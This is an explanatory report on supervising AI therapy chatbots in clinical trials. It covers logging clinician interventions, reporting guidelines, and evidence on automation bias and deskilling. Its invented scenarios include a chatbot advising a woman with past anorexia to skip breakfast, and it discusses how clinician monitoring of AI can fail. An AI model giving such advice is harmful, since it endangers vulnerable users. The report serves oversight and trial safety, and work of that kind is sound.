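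In the invented trial, suppose one dangerous exchange in four would hurt someone if nobody stepped in, and stepping in always prevents the harm. About four participants would come to harm in eight weeks with the alert and one clinician, compared with about 14 without them. If a paper reported four injuries among 200 participants, that rate would apply only to the supervised system and would greatly understate the harm from using the system alone.

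Researchers can recover some of the lost information by publishing every intervention along with the message that prompted it. This will undercount the dangers, because it includes only those that someone recognized. Researchers could help correct the count by also running the planted transcripts suggested earlier for training through the alert. If the alert and the clinician together found 72 percent of the planted dangers and recognized 40 real ones, the true number of real dangers was probably around 56.

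Withdrawals can make a system look better than it is. Out of 100 people using another invented system, 90 improve by an average of six points, while the psychologist withdraws ten whose depression has worsened by four. The average improvement is five points if the data include those ten, but six if they are left out. E6(R3) warns that losing data already collected can bias a trial's conclusions, especially about safety. Researchers should keep measuring people after taking them off the system, if those people agree, and count them in the group to which they were assigned.

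Under the guideline, participants' safety and well-being should prevail over the interests of science, so researchers must not let a doubtful conversation run just so that the results reflect the system alone. To learn how the system performs unaided, they should use simulated participants or reduce supervision in stages for people at low risk.

Defenders of supervised trials can reasonably answer the whole complaint by saying that perhaps nobody intends to use the system unsupervised. HB 5003 allows AI only as an adjunct to the services of licensed professionals. If clinics will use the system that way, the treatment is the system and clinician together, and testing the system alone would be of little practical interest.

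The reply holds only if later patients get the same supervision. A clinic with 2,000 clients who wrote as often as the invented participants would have about 111 hours of reading a day, and it would be under strong pressure to rely on the alert instead. If it did, it would be offering a treatment the trial never tested. The published results should therefore state who read what, how quickly they responded and which written rules they followed, so that a clinic can copy the supervision along with the software. If the sponsor expects clinics to supervise less, it should test that arrangement before selling it.

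## Documenting supervision

A clinic can copy a trial's supervision only if the supervisors wrote down what they did. HB 5003 requires the clinician to document supervision, but only "in accordance with the research protocol". A protocol that required one signature a month would satisfy the bill, so researchers who want a useful record have to design it themselves.

### What the bill and the guideline require

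The bill's other records, such as the record of safety incidents and the annual report to the state described earlier, concern the program as a whole. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly also requires the annual report to cover protocol changes, and it gives the medical center 10 business days to tell the state if the IRB suspends or ends its approval.

The clinician's notes never have to leave the hospital. If a psychologist corrected 40 dangerous replies in a year and nobody was badly hurt, the annual report could truthfully list no serious adverse events. When the state evaluated the programs in 2029, it wouldn't know how much of that result was due to the psychologist. Legislators could fix this by requiring the annual report to include the number of interventions.

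Under the European Medicines Agency edition of E6(R3), the guideline on good clinical practice, investigators may not need to document delegation for work that is part of ordinary clinical practice. Reading a chatbot's transcripts is not generally part of ordinary practice yet, so a trial should list everyone who does it. Records of trial-specific training should generally exist before the trial starts.

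The guideline also requires source records, which hold the original observations about each participant. These records should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original, accurate and complete, and anyone who changes an entry must leave the first version readable. In an AI trial, the transcripts and the psychologist's notes should both count as source records. A note written on Friday about transcripts read on Monday would not be contemporaneous.

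Investigators must report serious adverse events to the sponsor immediately, with a judgment about what caused them. These events include deaths, hospital stays and, generally, important medical events that may "require intervention to prevent serious outcomes". A suicidal crisis that the psychologist defused by telephone might therefore qualify. Advice to skip breakfast probably wouldn't qualify if the psychologist called the woman in time, because nothing medical happened to her. The supervision record may be the only place where such advice appears.

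### What a useful entry contains

This invented entry covers the night when the system gave the woman with anorexia its diet advice.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Participant and system | Participant 031; model version 2.3, standing instructions of May 4 |
| What was reviewed | Conversation 17, all 22 exchanges |
| Reviewer | R.K., psychologist |
| Timing | Reply sent 2:07 a.m.; transcript opened 6:41, closed 6:49 |
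| Judgment | Exchange 14: advice to skip breakfast and count calories, after she described disgust at eating. Unsafe if she has an eating disorder; none on file |
| Action | Called at 6:55. She reported past anorexia. Corrected the advice, paused her access, arranged an examination, told the sponsor |
| Reason for taking no action | Exchange 5: system misunderstood a joke about her boss. She corrected it and carried on |

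To reproduce the fault, the company needs the model version and the standing instructions. From the times, an IRB can see that the review came four hours and 34 minutes after the reply and compare that delay with the limit in the protocol.

Supervisors most often decide not to intervene. Unless they record a reason, nobody can later tell whether they made a considered decision or overlooked the exchange. Requiring a reason for every harmless exchange would be excessive, so the protocol could require one only when an alert flagged the exchange or the supervisor hesitated over it.

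### Who uses the record

The first person who needs the entry is the next clinician on duty. Whoever takes over at nine has to know that the woman may also skip lunch and that someone should call her at noon, so the record should be short, with unfinished tasks at the top. It should also carry concerns forward from week to week, so that a reader on Thursday knows about the suicidal thoughts a participant disclosed on Monday.

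The sponsor's monitors, the IRB and regulators use the record to check the supervision. They didn't witness it, so they need names and times that the clinician can't change without detection. A psychologist who typed the times by hand could enter 6:41 for a transcript opened at noon. Software should record the names and times in what E6(R3) calls an audit trail, a secure, time-stamped history of who entered or changed what.

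Readers of the published trial need to know how many conversations clinicians read, how soon they read them, and how often they intervened. The researchers have to define these measures before the first participant enrolls. If one hospital counts every corrected message as an intervention and another counts only telephone calls, their combined total will be meaningless.

### What the reporting guidelines cover

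Medical researchers use reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a protocol or paper should contain. Of the several that deal with AI, three cover trials and early clinical studies. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents SPIRIT-AI, which covers protocols. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which covers reports of finished randomized trials. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) introduces DECIDE-AI, which covers early, small studies in which an AI system informs real decisions about patients.

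| Guideline | Human interaction with the AI | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI | Whether people handle the system's input, what expertise users need, and how the output will affect care | Plans to find and analyze errors, or a reason for having none |
| CONSORT-AI | The same points for the finished trial, and any departure from the planned way of making decisions | Results of any error analysis and how the researchers found the errors, or a reason for not looking |
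| DECIDE-AI | Users' training, whether they used the system as intended, and when and why they departed from its recommendations | How the researchers defined and found significant errors, how often they occurred, their apparent causes, whether anyone could correct them, and their possible effect on care |

These checklists best fit systems such as scan-reading programs, where a clinician supplies the image, receives a probability and decides what to do. In AI therapy, the participant supplies the input and receives the output, while the supervisor reads the conversation without taking part in it. None of the checklists has an item on what share of conversations a clinician read or how soon. The nearest item is in CONSORT-AI, where Liu and colleagues want researchers to describe later interventions that can affect outcomes. A telephone call to a participant after the AI gives a bad reply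 is such an intervention.

Liu and colleagues let the investigator decide what counts as a performance error. The investigator in a therapy trial therefore has to specify whether a cold reply counts, and readers learn very little from a paper that reports "no errors" without a definition.

Most trials of generative AI report less than CONSORT-AI requires. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, checked 74 reports of medical trials. Only 25 fully described how people interacted with the AI, including one of the 14 mental health reports. Twenty-seven fully covered performance errors, and 17 fully covered the AI's version. Ko and colleagues counted an item as fully reported only if the report answered every question under it. This is a harsh standard, but on average the reports answered 69 percent of the questions about human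 interaction.

The nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI documented human interaction better than the others, but did not document errors or versions significantly better. Full compliance would not be enough either, because CONSORT-AI has no item for the standing instructions, which only 20 of the 74 reports gave.

The general guidelines that SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI extend both have 2025 editions. The *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* puts more emphasis on assessing harms and describing the treatment, and ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement* lists new items on harms and on how researchers delivered the treatment. According to NDORMS, a department of the University of Oxford, the CONSORT revision merged in four existing extensions, but not the AI extension.

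SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI appear unchanged. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review from August 2026, still lists the 2020 version of SPIRIT-AI. Until someone revises them, an IRB can require a supervision report as a condition of approval. A review of AI in cancer radiotherapy, *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* (2026), recommends something similar, a record of how clinicians review, override or act on a model's recommendations.

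### What an empty log proves

A trial can end without the supervising clinician ever stopping the AI system, as the AMIE study in Boston did. A log with no interventions may mean that the system was safe, that the clinician wasn't paying attention, or that the protocol's criteria for intervening were too narrow to cover what went wrong. Researchers can collect evidence to distinguish these explanations.

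One method is to mix planted errors, such as the transcripts suggested earlier for training, with the real conversations. Airport security agencies test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Suppose the psychologist catches 36 of 40 planted dangers, or 90 percent, and records none in the real conversations. If there had been two real dangers, the chance of missing both would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. The empty log is then good evidence that the system rarely or never produced the kind of danger tested.

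A psychologist who caught only 12 of the 40 would have a 70 percent chance of missing any given danger. The chance of missing eight in a row would be 0.7^8, or about 6 percent, so this psychologist could easily have missed several dangers and left the same empty log. Both calculations assume that the planted dangers are as hard to spot as real ones and that each miss is independent.

Planted errors reveal little about bad criteria if the people who write the errors work from those criteria. If the protocol covers only suicide and violence, the psychologist may catch every planted suicide threat and still ignore the diet advice. A second clinician can expose this by reading some of the same conversations without knowing what the psychologist decided, and using their own clinical judgment. If the second clinician finds a danger that the psychologist didn't flag, either the psychologist missed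 something the criteria cover, or the criteria don't cover it and probably need changing.

Szoke and colleagues suggest that experts screen a random selection of several hundred sample conversations to see whether an AI tool does what its designers intended. Random selection works for that purpose because ordinary behavior shows up in almost any sample, but it can miss dangerous exchanges, which are rarer. In the invented trial with 2,000 exchanges a day, one of them dangerous, a second reader checking a random 5 percent would spend about half an hour a day and see roughly three dangerous exchanges in eight weeks. The sample should therefore include extra conversations from participants who are at higher risk or whose symptoms have worsened.

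Review times are the easiest evidence to collect, since the software already has them. At 20 seconds an exchange, a conversation of 60 exchanges takes 20 minutes to read, so a psychologist who closes it after 90 seconds hasn't read it all. A long review time doesn't prove that the psychologist read the conversation, because a transcript can stay open while they do something else.

| Explanation for an empty log | Planted errors | Blinded second reader | Review times |
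|---|---|---|---|
| Safe system, attentive clinician | Clinician catches most | Finds little or nothing | Long enough to read |
| Inattentive clinician | Clinician misses many | Finds dangers that meet the criteria | Often too short |
| Criteria too narrow | Clinician catches those that fit the criteria | Finds dangers outside the criteria | Long enough to read |

A log can also be empty because the psychologist called a participant and forgot to record it. The researchers can check by asking participants at the end of the trial whether anyone on the team contacted them.

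Clinicians should know about these tests before they agree to supervise. Vasey and colleagues' expert group concluded that people who use an AI system in a study count as study participants, because the researchers collect data about them too. The same reasoning applies to anyone whose mistakes the researchers intend to count, including a supervising psychologist, who isn't quite a user in that sense. The psychologist can consent to planted errors in general without learning when they will appear.

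### Paperwork, blame and privacy

Clinicians may object that filling in forms will replace paying attention. If each of the 200 participants in the invented trial has one conversation a day and each entry takes two minutes, the entries would take six hours and 40 minutes a day. Software should therefore fill in the version, names and times. If the psychologist then spends five seconds marking each harmless conversation and 30 seconds explaining a decision on each of the 41 or so flagged exchanges, the work takes about 37 minutes. E6(R3) supports this approach, since under it sponsors should not burden investigators unnecessarily and investigators should avoid needless copying. But the psychologist can easily click without reading, so a short form needs the checks on attention even more than a long one.

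Another worry is that the log will mainly help people assign blame. If it listed every decision the psychologist made but nothing about what the company knew, it could create the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. The log should therefore show when the company passed on complaints from other hospitals, when it updated the system and how long it took to answer requests. A complete log can also protect a careful clinician. After the participant broke his wrist at his brother's home, it could show that no alarm had gone off and that the psychologist had read his earlier conversations on time.

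Fear of blame can still make the notes uninformative, because a worried psychologist may write only "reviewed, no concerns" every day. Researchers can respond to missed planted errors with more training instead of discipline, but they can't promise to keep the results private. Monitors, auditors, the IRB and regulators can access trial records on request under E6(R3), and a court might order their release. This is a drawback of keeping a log, but without one a careful psychologist would have little evidence to give an inquiry beyond their own memory.

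The privacy objection is harder to answer, because therapy transcripts are among the most sensitive records a hospital can hold, and every check on supervision adds another reader. To limit exposure, the log can identify participants by code and exchanges by number, while the transcripts stay in a separate store that records who opens them. Szoke and colleagues say that AI tools that process therapy transcripts should store them securely, restrict access to authorized clinicians and delete them according to a retention policy. In a trial, the transcripts must be kept until the required retention period ends, and some readers won't be clinicians. The consent form should state plainly that a second reader, the sponsor's monitors and government inspectors may see the conversations. Some participants will then confide less, and they could withhold signs of risk as well as embarrassing details.

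The earlier suggestion to publish each intervention with the message that prompted it would expose participants if researchers printed the exact words, because a story about a bullying brother can identify someone even without a name. Researchers can instead publish a paraphrase and keep the original for inspectors. The entry for the woman's case might read: "Undisclosed eating disorder; system advised skipping a meal; clinician called within five hours."

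## Over-reliance on automated therapy

Over-reliance means depending on an AI system more than its performance warrants. A supervising clinician over-relies on a therapy system by no longer checking it properly. For example, a psychologist may open every transcript on time and complete the log, but still approve a dangerous reply because the last 500 were fine. A participant over-relies on the system by turning to it instead of to friends, a therapist or the emergency services, and a clinic does so by letting it replace staff whose work it can't do. Over-reliance by a clinic can also make over-reliance by its clinicians worse, because employing fewer therapists leaves those who remain with more transcripts to read and less time for each.

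### Justified reliance

Heavy reliance on software is sometimes justified. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, software scored the risk of each mammogram, and one radiologist instead of the usual two read most of the low-risk ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading, and cut the radiologists' reading by 44 percent. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. A hospital is right to let this software decide when one reader is enough, because a large trial has measured the results of doing so.

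Therapy chatbots don't have this kind of evidence yet. Nobody knows during the trial whether the system is excellent, so the psychologist has to decide whether to read the transcripts based on the evidence available at the time. This is true even though, strictly speaking, skipping them wouldn't be over-reliance if the system later proved excellent.

Clinicians can also rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The researchers conclude that unless radiologists can correct this, it is usually better to give a case either to a human or to the AI than to a human with AI help.

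### Automation bias and lapses of attention

Automation bias leads clinicians to make errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice from software despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies this distinction to psychological practice. Suppose a therapy chatbot gives diet advice to a woman who has written that eating disgusts her. Her psychologist would make an error of commission by accepting the advice because a program rated the conversation as safe, or an error of omission by never opening the conversation because no alert went off.

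Most measurements of errors from over-reliance come from diagnosis, not therapy. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 residents, also found that more training made doctors less susceptible. Real systems are wrong less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient's care depended on the radiologists' answers, so the effect in a clinic could be quite different.

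Errors of omission may matter more to a supervisor who depends on alerts. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the software failed to mark, the readers typically found 71 percent without it but only 39 percent with it. The study was small and included unusually many software errors, but it suggests that an alert can make people worse at finding the dangers it misses. Assistants who read all of a trial's conversations as a backup to the alert should therefore not know which ones it flagged.

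Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured over-reliance and under-reliance in the same 46 physicians. Each physician answered 16 questions about skin disease, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong and the system was right. They kept their answer in only 31 of the 48 cases where they had been right and the system was wrong. They therefore trusted the system too much in 17 cases and too little in 61. Accepting every answer the system gave would have raised their accuracy to about 87.5 percent.

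Physicians who thought that a source supported the system's wrong answer kept their own correct answer in 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. Chanda and colleagues regard this as a safety risk. But every physician saw the sources, so the study can't show that hiding them would have helped. Physicians who already found a wrong answer convincing may also have judged its sources generously. A therapy system could similarly make its diet advice seem supported by presenting it as an exercise from the treatment manual.

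Checking messages that an AI system has drafted for patients is closer to what a supervising psychologist does. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, the patient safety researcher Raj Ratwani describes a study in which 75 percent of physicians missed an error in such a message. The earlier calculation assumed that a clinician would recognize 80 percent of the dangerous exchanges an alert flagged, so the two together would catch 72 percent of all dangerous exchanges. If the clinician recognized only 25 percent of those flagged, the two would catch fewer than a quarter of the total. A psychologist alerted to an exchange will probably do better than a physician hurrying through an inbox, but 80 percent may be optimistic.

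People also find it hard to keep looking for something that rarely happens. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, uses the term "automation complacency" for poor monitoring of automated systems, especially very reliable ones. At the rates assumed earlier, a psychologist would read for about 11 hours on average to find one bad reply. Improving the system can therefore do less good than expected. If an update cut dangerous replies from two a week to one, but the psychologist, who now saw fewer of them, caught 50 percent instead of 80, the average number missed each week would rise from 0.4 to 0.5.

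### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on AI may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced software for spotting growths in the colon. Once introduced, the software was on for some examinations and off for others, depending on the date. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 done without the software in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

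The drop of six percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Differences between the patients are harder to rule out, because patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier or later period. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, though the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of advanced growths per examination hardly changed.

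A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI in colonoscopies. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimeters in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had the software and 27.2 percent after it was removed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Inexperienced doctors found more growths while they had the software but kept no clear benefit afterward.

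Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the Polish doctors had got used to the software finding growths rather than forgotten how to find them, and the effect might fade once they stopped using it. However, the Norwegian trial could have missed a modest loss of skill, because it counted only larger growths and some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

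For a supervising psychologist, the comparable skill is noticing danger in a conversation that no alert has flagged. Researchers could copy the Polish arrangement by hiding the alerts on randomly chosen days until the psychologist has finished reading the conversations. If the psychologist catches fewer planted errors on those days as the trial goes on, they are probably relying on the alerts.

### Clinician vigilance as a safeguard

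*The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) argues that people are prone to error and that their vigilance is an unreliable safeguard against AI mistakes. It suggests designing the use of AI to help clinicians stay vigilant, instead of just expecting them to.

Most of the later evidence supports them. The AI-trained physicians in the Qazi experiment followed planted errors, as did the dermatologists who thought the sources supported a wrong answer. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, points out that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output. This assumes that clinicians can reliably catch a complex system's errors while looking after patients, which Toro-Tobon considers fragile.

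*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides some evidence against over-reliance. It describes a randomized trial of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, so it is unlikely that the physicians copied what it wrote. However, the notes would also have been indistinguishable if the physicians had ignored the chatbot.

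*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a JAMA essay from August 2026, goes much further than Adler-Milstein and colleagues. It argues that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, physicians who correct it will tend to make care worse. According to Epocrates, one of the essay's four authors runs an AI clinic company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. Their argument still has some support. Physicians in Chanda's study would have scored higher by accepting every AI answer, and overseers in the g-AMIE study made the AI's diagnoses worse more often than better.

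The essay concerns medical tasks such as diagnosis and prescribing, not psychotherapy. In a therapy trial, nobody has yet shown that the AI is better than a therapist. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of a supervisor whose job is to prevent rare disasters. A psychologist who interrupts ten harmless conversations and stops one that would have ended in a suicide attempt has done the job well, despite low accuracy.

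### Participants who depend on the system

Someone who uses a therapy system every night isn't necessarily over-relying on it. He might, for example, go back to his old choir with its encouragement. A man who uses the system for only ten minutes a day has a more worrying habit if he cancels his therapist's appointments because he thinks he no longer needs them.

Evidence about dependence comes mostly from general chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* (Refoua, Gigi and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 584 users of generative AI. Twenty-nine percent had used it for emotional support or coping advice, and among those in severe distress the figure was 47 percent. Refoua and colleagues warn that a constantly available, affirming chatbot can foster an attachment that displaces human relationships. The survey figures measure use, not dependence. People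 may also turn to chatbots because they are already lonely, so a survey can't easily show that a chatbot isolated them.

Some of the therapists surveyed by Blease and colleagues blamed clients' reliance on AI for delays in seeking help and, in one case, partly for a hospital admission. These are clinicians' impressions of individual cases, but they describe the outcome a trial most needs to detect.

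A randomized trial could show more than a survey can about whether an AI system reduces people's contact with others. Researchers could ask participants with and without the system how often they saw friends, kept appointments and contacted someone in a crisis. If these contacts fell only among those with the system, it would probably be the cause. Researchers could also ask two questions based on Refoua and colleagues' checklist for users: whether the chatbot is replacing a conversation with a person, and whether the user feels anxious without it. Participants who report this anxiety may need a gradual reduction in access before the trial ends and an appointment with a person soon afterward.

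A participant may also believe that an experimental system is an established treatment. Research ethicists call this the therapeutic misconception and have studied it for decades in other medical trials, but direct evidence from AI therapy trials is scarce. The confusion is understandable when a licensed psychologist at a hospital enrolls someone and the system then talks like a therapist. HB 5003 requires the consent form to describe the treatment as experimental, but people can sign a form without understanding it. Before enrollment, researchers could ask each person whether anyone has shown that the treatment works, and explain again that it is experimental to those who answer yes.

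### The adjunct rule

The Illinois General Assembly's bill allows AI systems in a trial "only as adjuncts to, and not replacements for," the services of licensed mental health professionals. This is the bill's most direct protection against over-reliance. Participants still have a human to talk to, and the clinic needs enough staff to provide that care. A therapist who meets a participant in person may also notice weight loss that the participant never mentions to the system.

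The rule's effectiveness would depend on how much human care it guaranteed, and the bill doesn't specify an amount. A clinic that replaced weekly sessions with a 15-minute call each month could still describe the system as an adjunct. The protocol should set a minimum amount of human care, and the researchers should compare attendance before and during the trial. If 40 participants attended a total of 36 sessions per week before enrolling but only 22 per week two months later, the system is probably replacing therapy, unless the people who stopped going had recovered.

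The rule also covers only the trial. Outside it, a clinic with 12 therapists, each seeing 25 clients, might keep only four therapists and leave the other 200 clients to the system. If the company then withdrew the product, the remaining therapists could not take those clients on. Other states try to prevent this replacement in ordinary care. According to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026), companies may not offer therapy there unless a licensed professional conducts it.

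The adjunct rule could backfire by excluding people who have no therapist, unless the trial provides one. Many of the people clinics most want to reach with AI are on waiting lists. A mediocre system might be a reasonable choice for someone facing a six-month wait but not for someone who could see a therapist tomorrow. The rule also seems to prevent trials of AI without a therapist, so clinics short of money may replace therapists without knowing which clients can safely use the system alone.

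### Whether the clinician's duties reduce over-reliance

Ultimate responsibility should make psychologists check AI output more carefully, because they will have to explain any errors they miss. The experiments on automation bias did not test this, since the doctors in them had no real patient or license at stake. The effect depends on clinicians feeling responsible for their judgments, and the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026), a report by a group of psychologists, warns that habitual reliance on AI tends to erode that feeling. If so, ultimate responsibility will have the least effect on clinicians who habitually rely on AI, even though they most need to check its output.

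Responsibility can also discourage clinicians from overruling a system. In Toro-Tobon's example, a doctor believes a lump in a patient's thyroid is a harmless cyst, but the software flags it as suspicious. A doctor who skips the biopsy has to document and justify the decision, and may be liable if the software was right. Similarly, the psychologist in the depression trial has to explain to the sponsor and the IRB any decision to stop the system, but usually doesn't have to explain letting it continue. The protocol could promise that nobody will penalize a clinician who pauses the system in good faith as a precaution.

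Training should help psychologists recognize errors, though the Qazi experiment shows that general training leaves many people vulnerable. According to the psychologists' report, clinicians can't notice an omission if they don't know what is missing. Someone who has never treated an eating disorder might read a friendly exchange about meals and not realize that the system should have asked about past anorexia. A course on the software won't fix this, so the trial needs a supervisor who knows the participants' conditions. Training may also backfire if clinicians come to believe that a certificate makes them immune to automation bias.

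A psychologist's duty to be available to intervene should limit the harm from misplaced trust in the system. A psychologist who learns that a participant has stopped seeing friends can call and arrange an appointment with a clinician. But the same duty may make participants trust the system more. A woman who knows that a psychologist supervises it may assume that the psychologist has approved its advice, or that someone will come if she writes at two in the morning that she has taken pills. If the psychologist reads transcripts only in the morning, no psychologist has approved the advice she gets overnight, and she could die waiting for help.

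This effect is plausible, but the research on automation bias doesn't test it. Before a trial, researchers could tell half of a group of volunteers that "a licensed psychologist supervises this system", and the other half that a psychologist checks messages by seven each morning and nobody is watching at night. They would then ask both groups what they would do in an emergency. Until someone runs this test, the more exact wording is safer, and the screen should show a crisis number beside it.

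Documentation can make a psychologist think through a decision, but only if the psychologist writes the entry. AHRQ notes that people remember information better when they produce it than when they read it, and that clinicians who use AI to write their notes may recall less about their patients. A log that the AI drafts and the psychologist signs would therefore create another opportunity for over-reliance, so the software should leave the judgment for the psychologist to write.

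### Judging before seeing the AI's view

The psychologists' report recommends that clinicians reason independently before they consult AI, whenever feasible. Clinicians who do this can compare their own view with the AI's answer. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomized trial that tested this approach to diagnosis with 70 clinicians. Compared with clinicians who had only conventional resources, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 points higher, and those who judged first scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance, so the trial is not evidence that judging first makes clinicians more accurate overall.

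A supervising clinician's main task is to resist bad advice, and overall accuracy doesn't measure how well they do it. The physicians in Chanda's study all answered before they saw the system's answer, but still gave up a correct answer in 17 of 48 cases. Answering first does at least leave a record of what the clinician thought before the software had any influence.

In a therapy trial, the screen could show the participant's message and hide the system's reply until the psychologist had noted what a good reply should do. For the woman who wrote that she had eaten too much and felt disgusting, the note might be "ask about eating disorders", and the system's suggestion to skip breakfast would then stand out. This would take too long for all 2,000 daily exchanges in the invented trial, but at 40 seconds each, the psychologist could do it for the 41 or so flagged exchanges and 100 unflagged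 ones in about 94 minutes. The software should mix the two groups and reveal the flags only at the end.

The log could then provide a direct measure of over-reliance, similar to the one Chanda and colleagues used. Imagine that the psychologist and the alert disagree about 20 exchanges in a month, and that a second clinician, who knows neither verdict, finds the alert right about 12 and the psychologist right about eight. After seeing the alert's verdict, the psychologist switches to it in nine of the 12 cases where it was right, but also in five of the eight where it was wrong, and so gives in too easily. Eight cases allow only a rough estimate, but they are enough to justify more practice with cases where the alert is falsely reassuring.

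Showing clinicians how reliable the AI's advice is likely to be has better experimental support than having them record their own judgment first, because the accuracy figures and traffic lights described earlier improved physicians' diagnostic scores. The two measures can be combined by showing the reliability rating only after the psychologist has recorded a judgment.

The program that produces the rating should not see the psychologist's judgment either. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave language models 61 difficult medical cases, with and without a clinician's opinion. When that opinion left out the correct diagnosis, the models' own lists included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average, even though the researchers had told the models to do their own analysis. GPT-4o's figure fell by almost 30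 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. If a rating program reads "no concerns" in the psychologist's notes and then rates the conversation as safe, the psychologist may mistake a repetition of their own view for an independent opinion.
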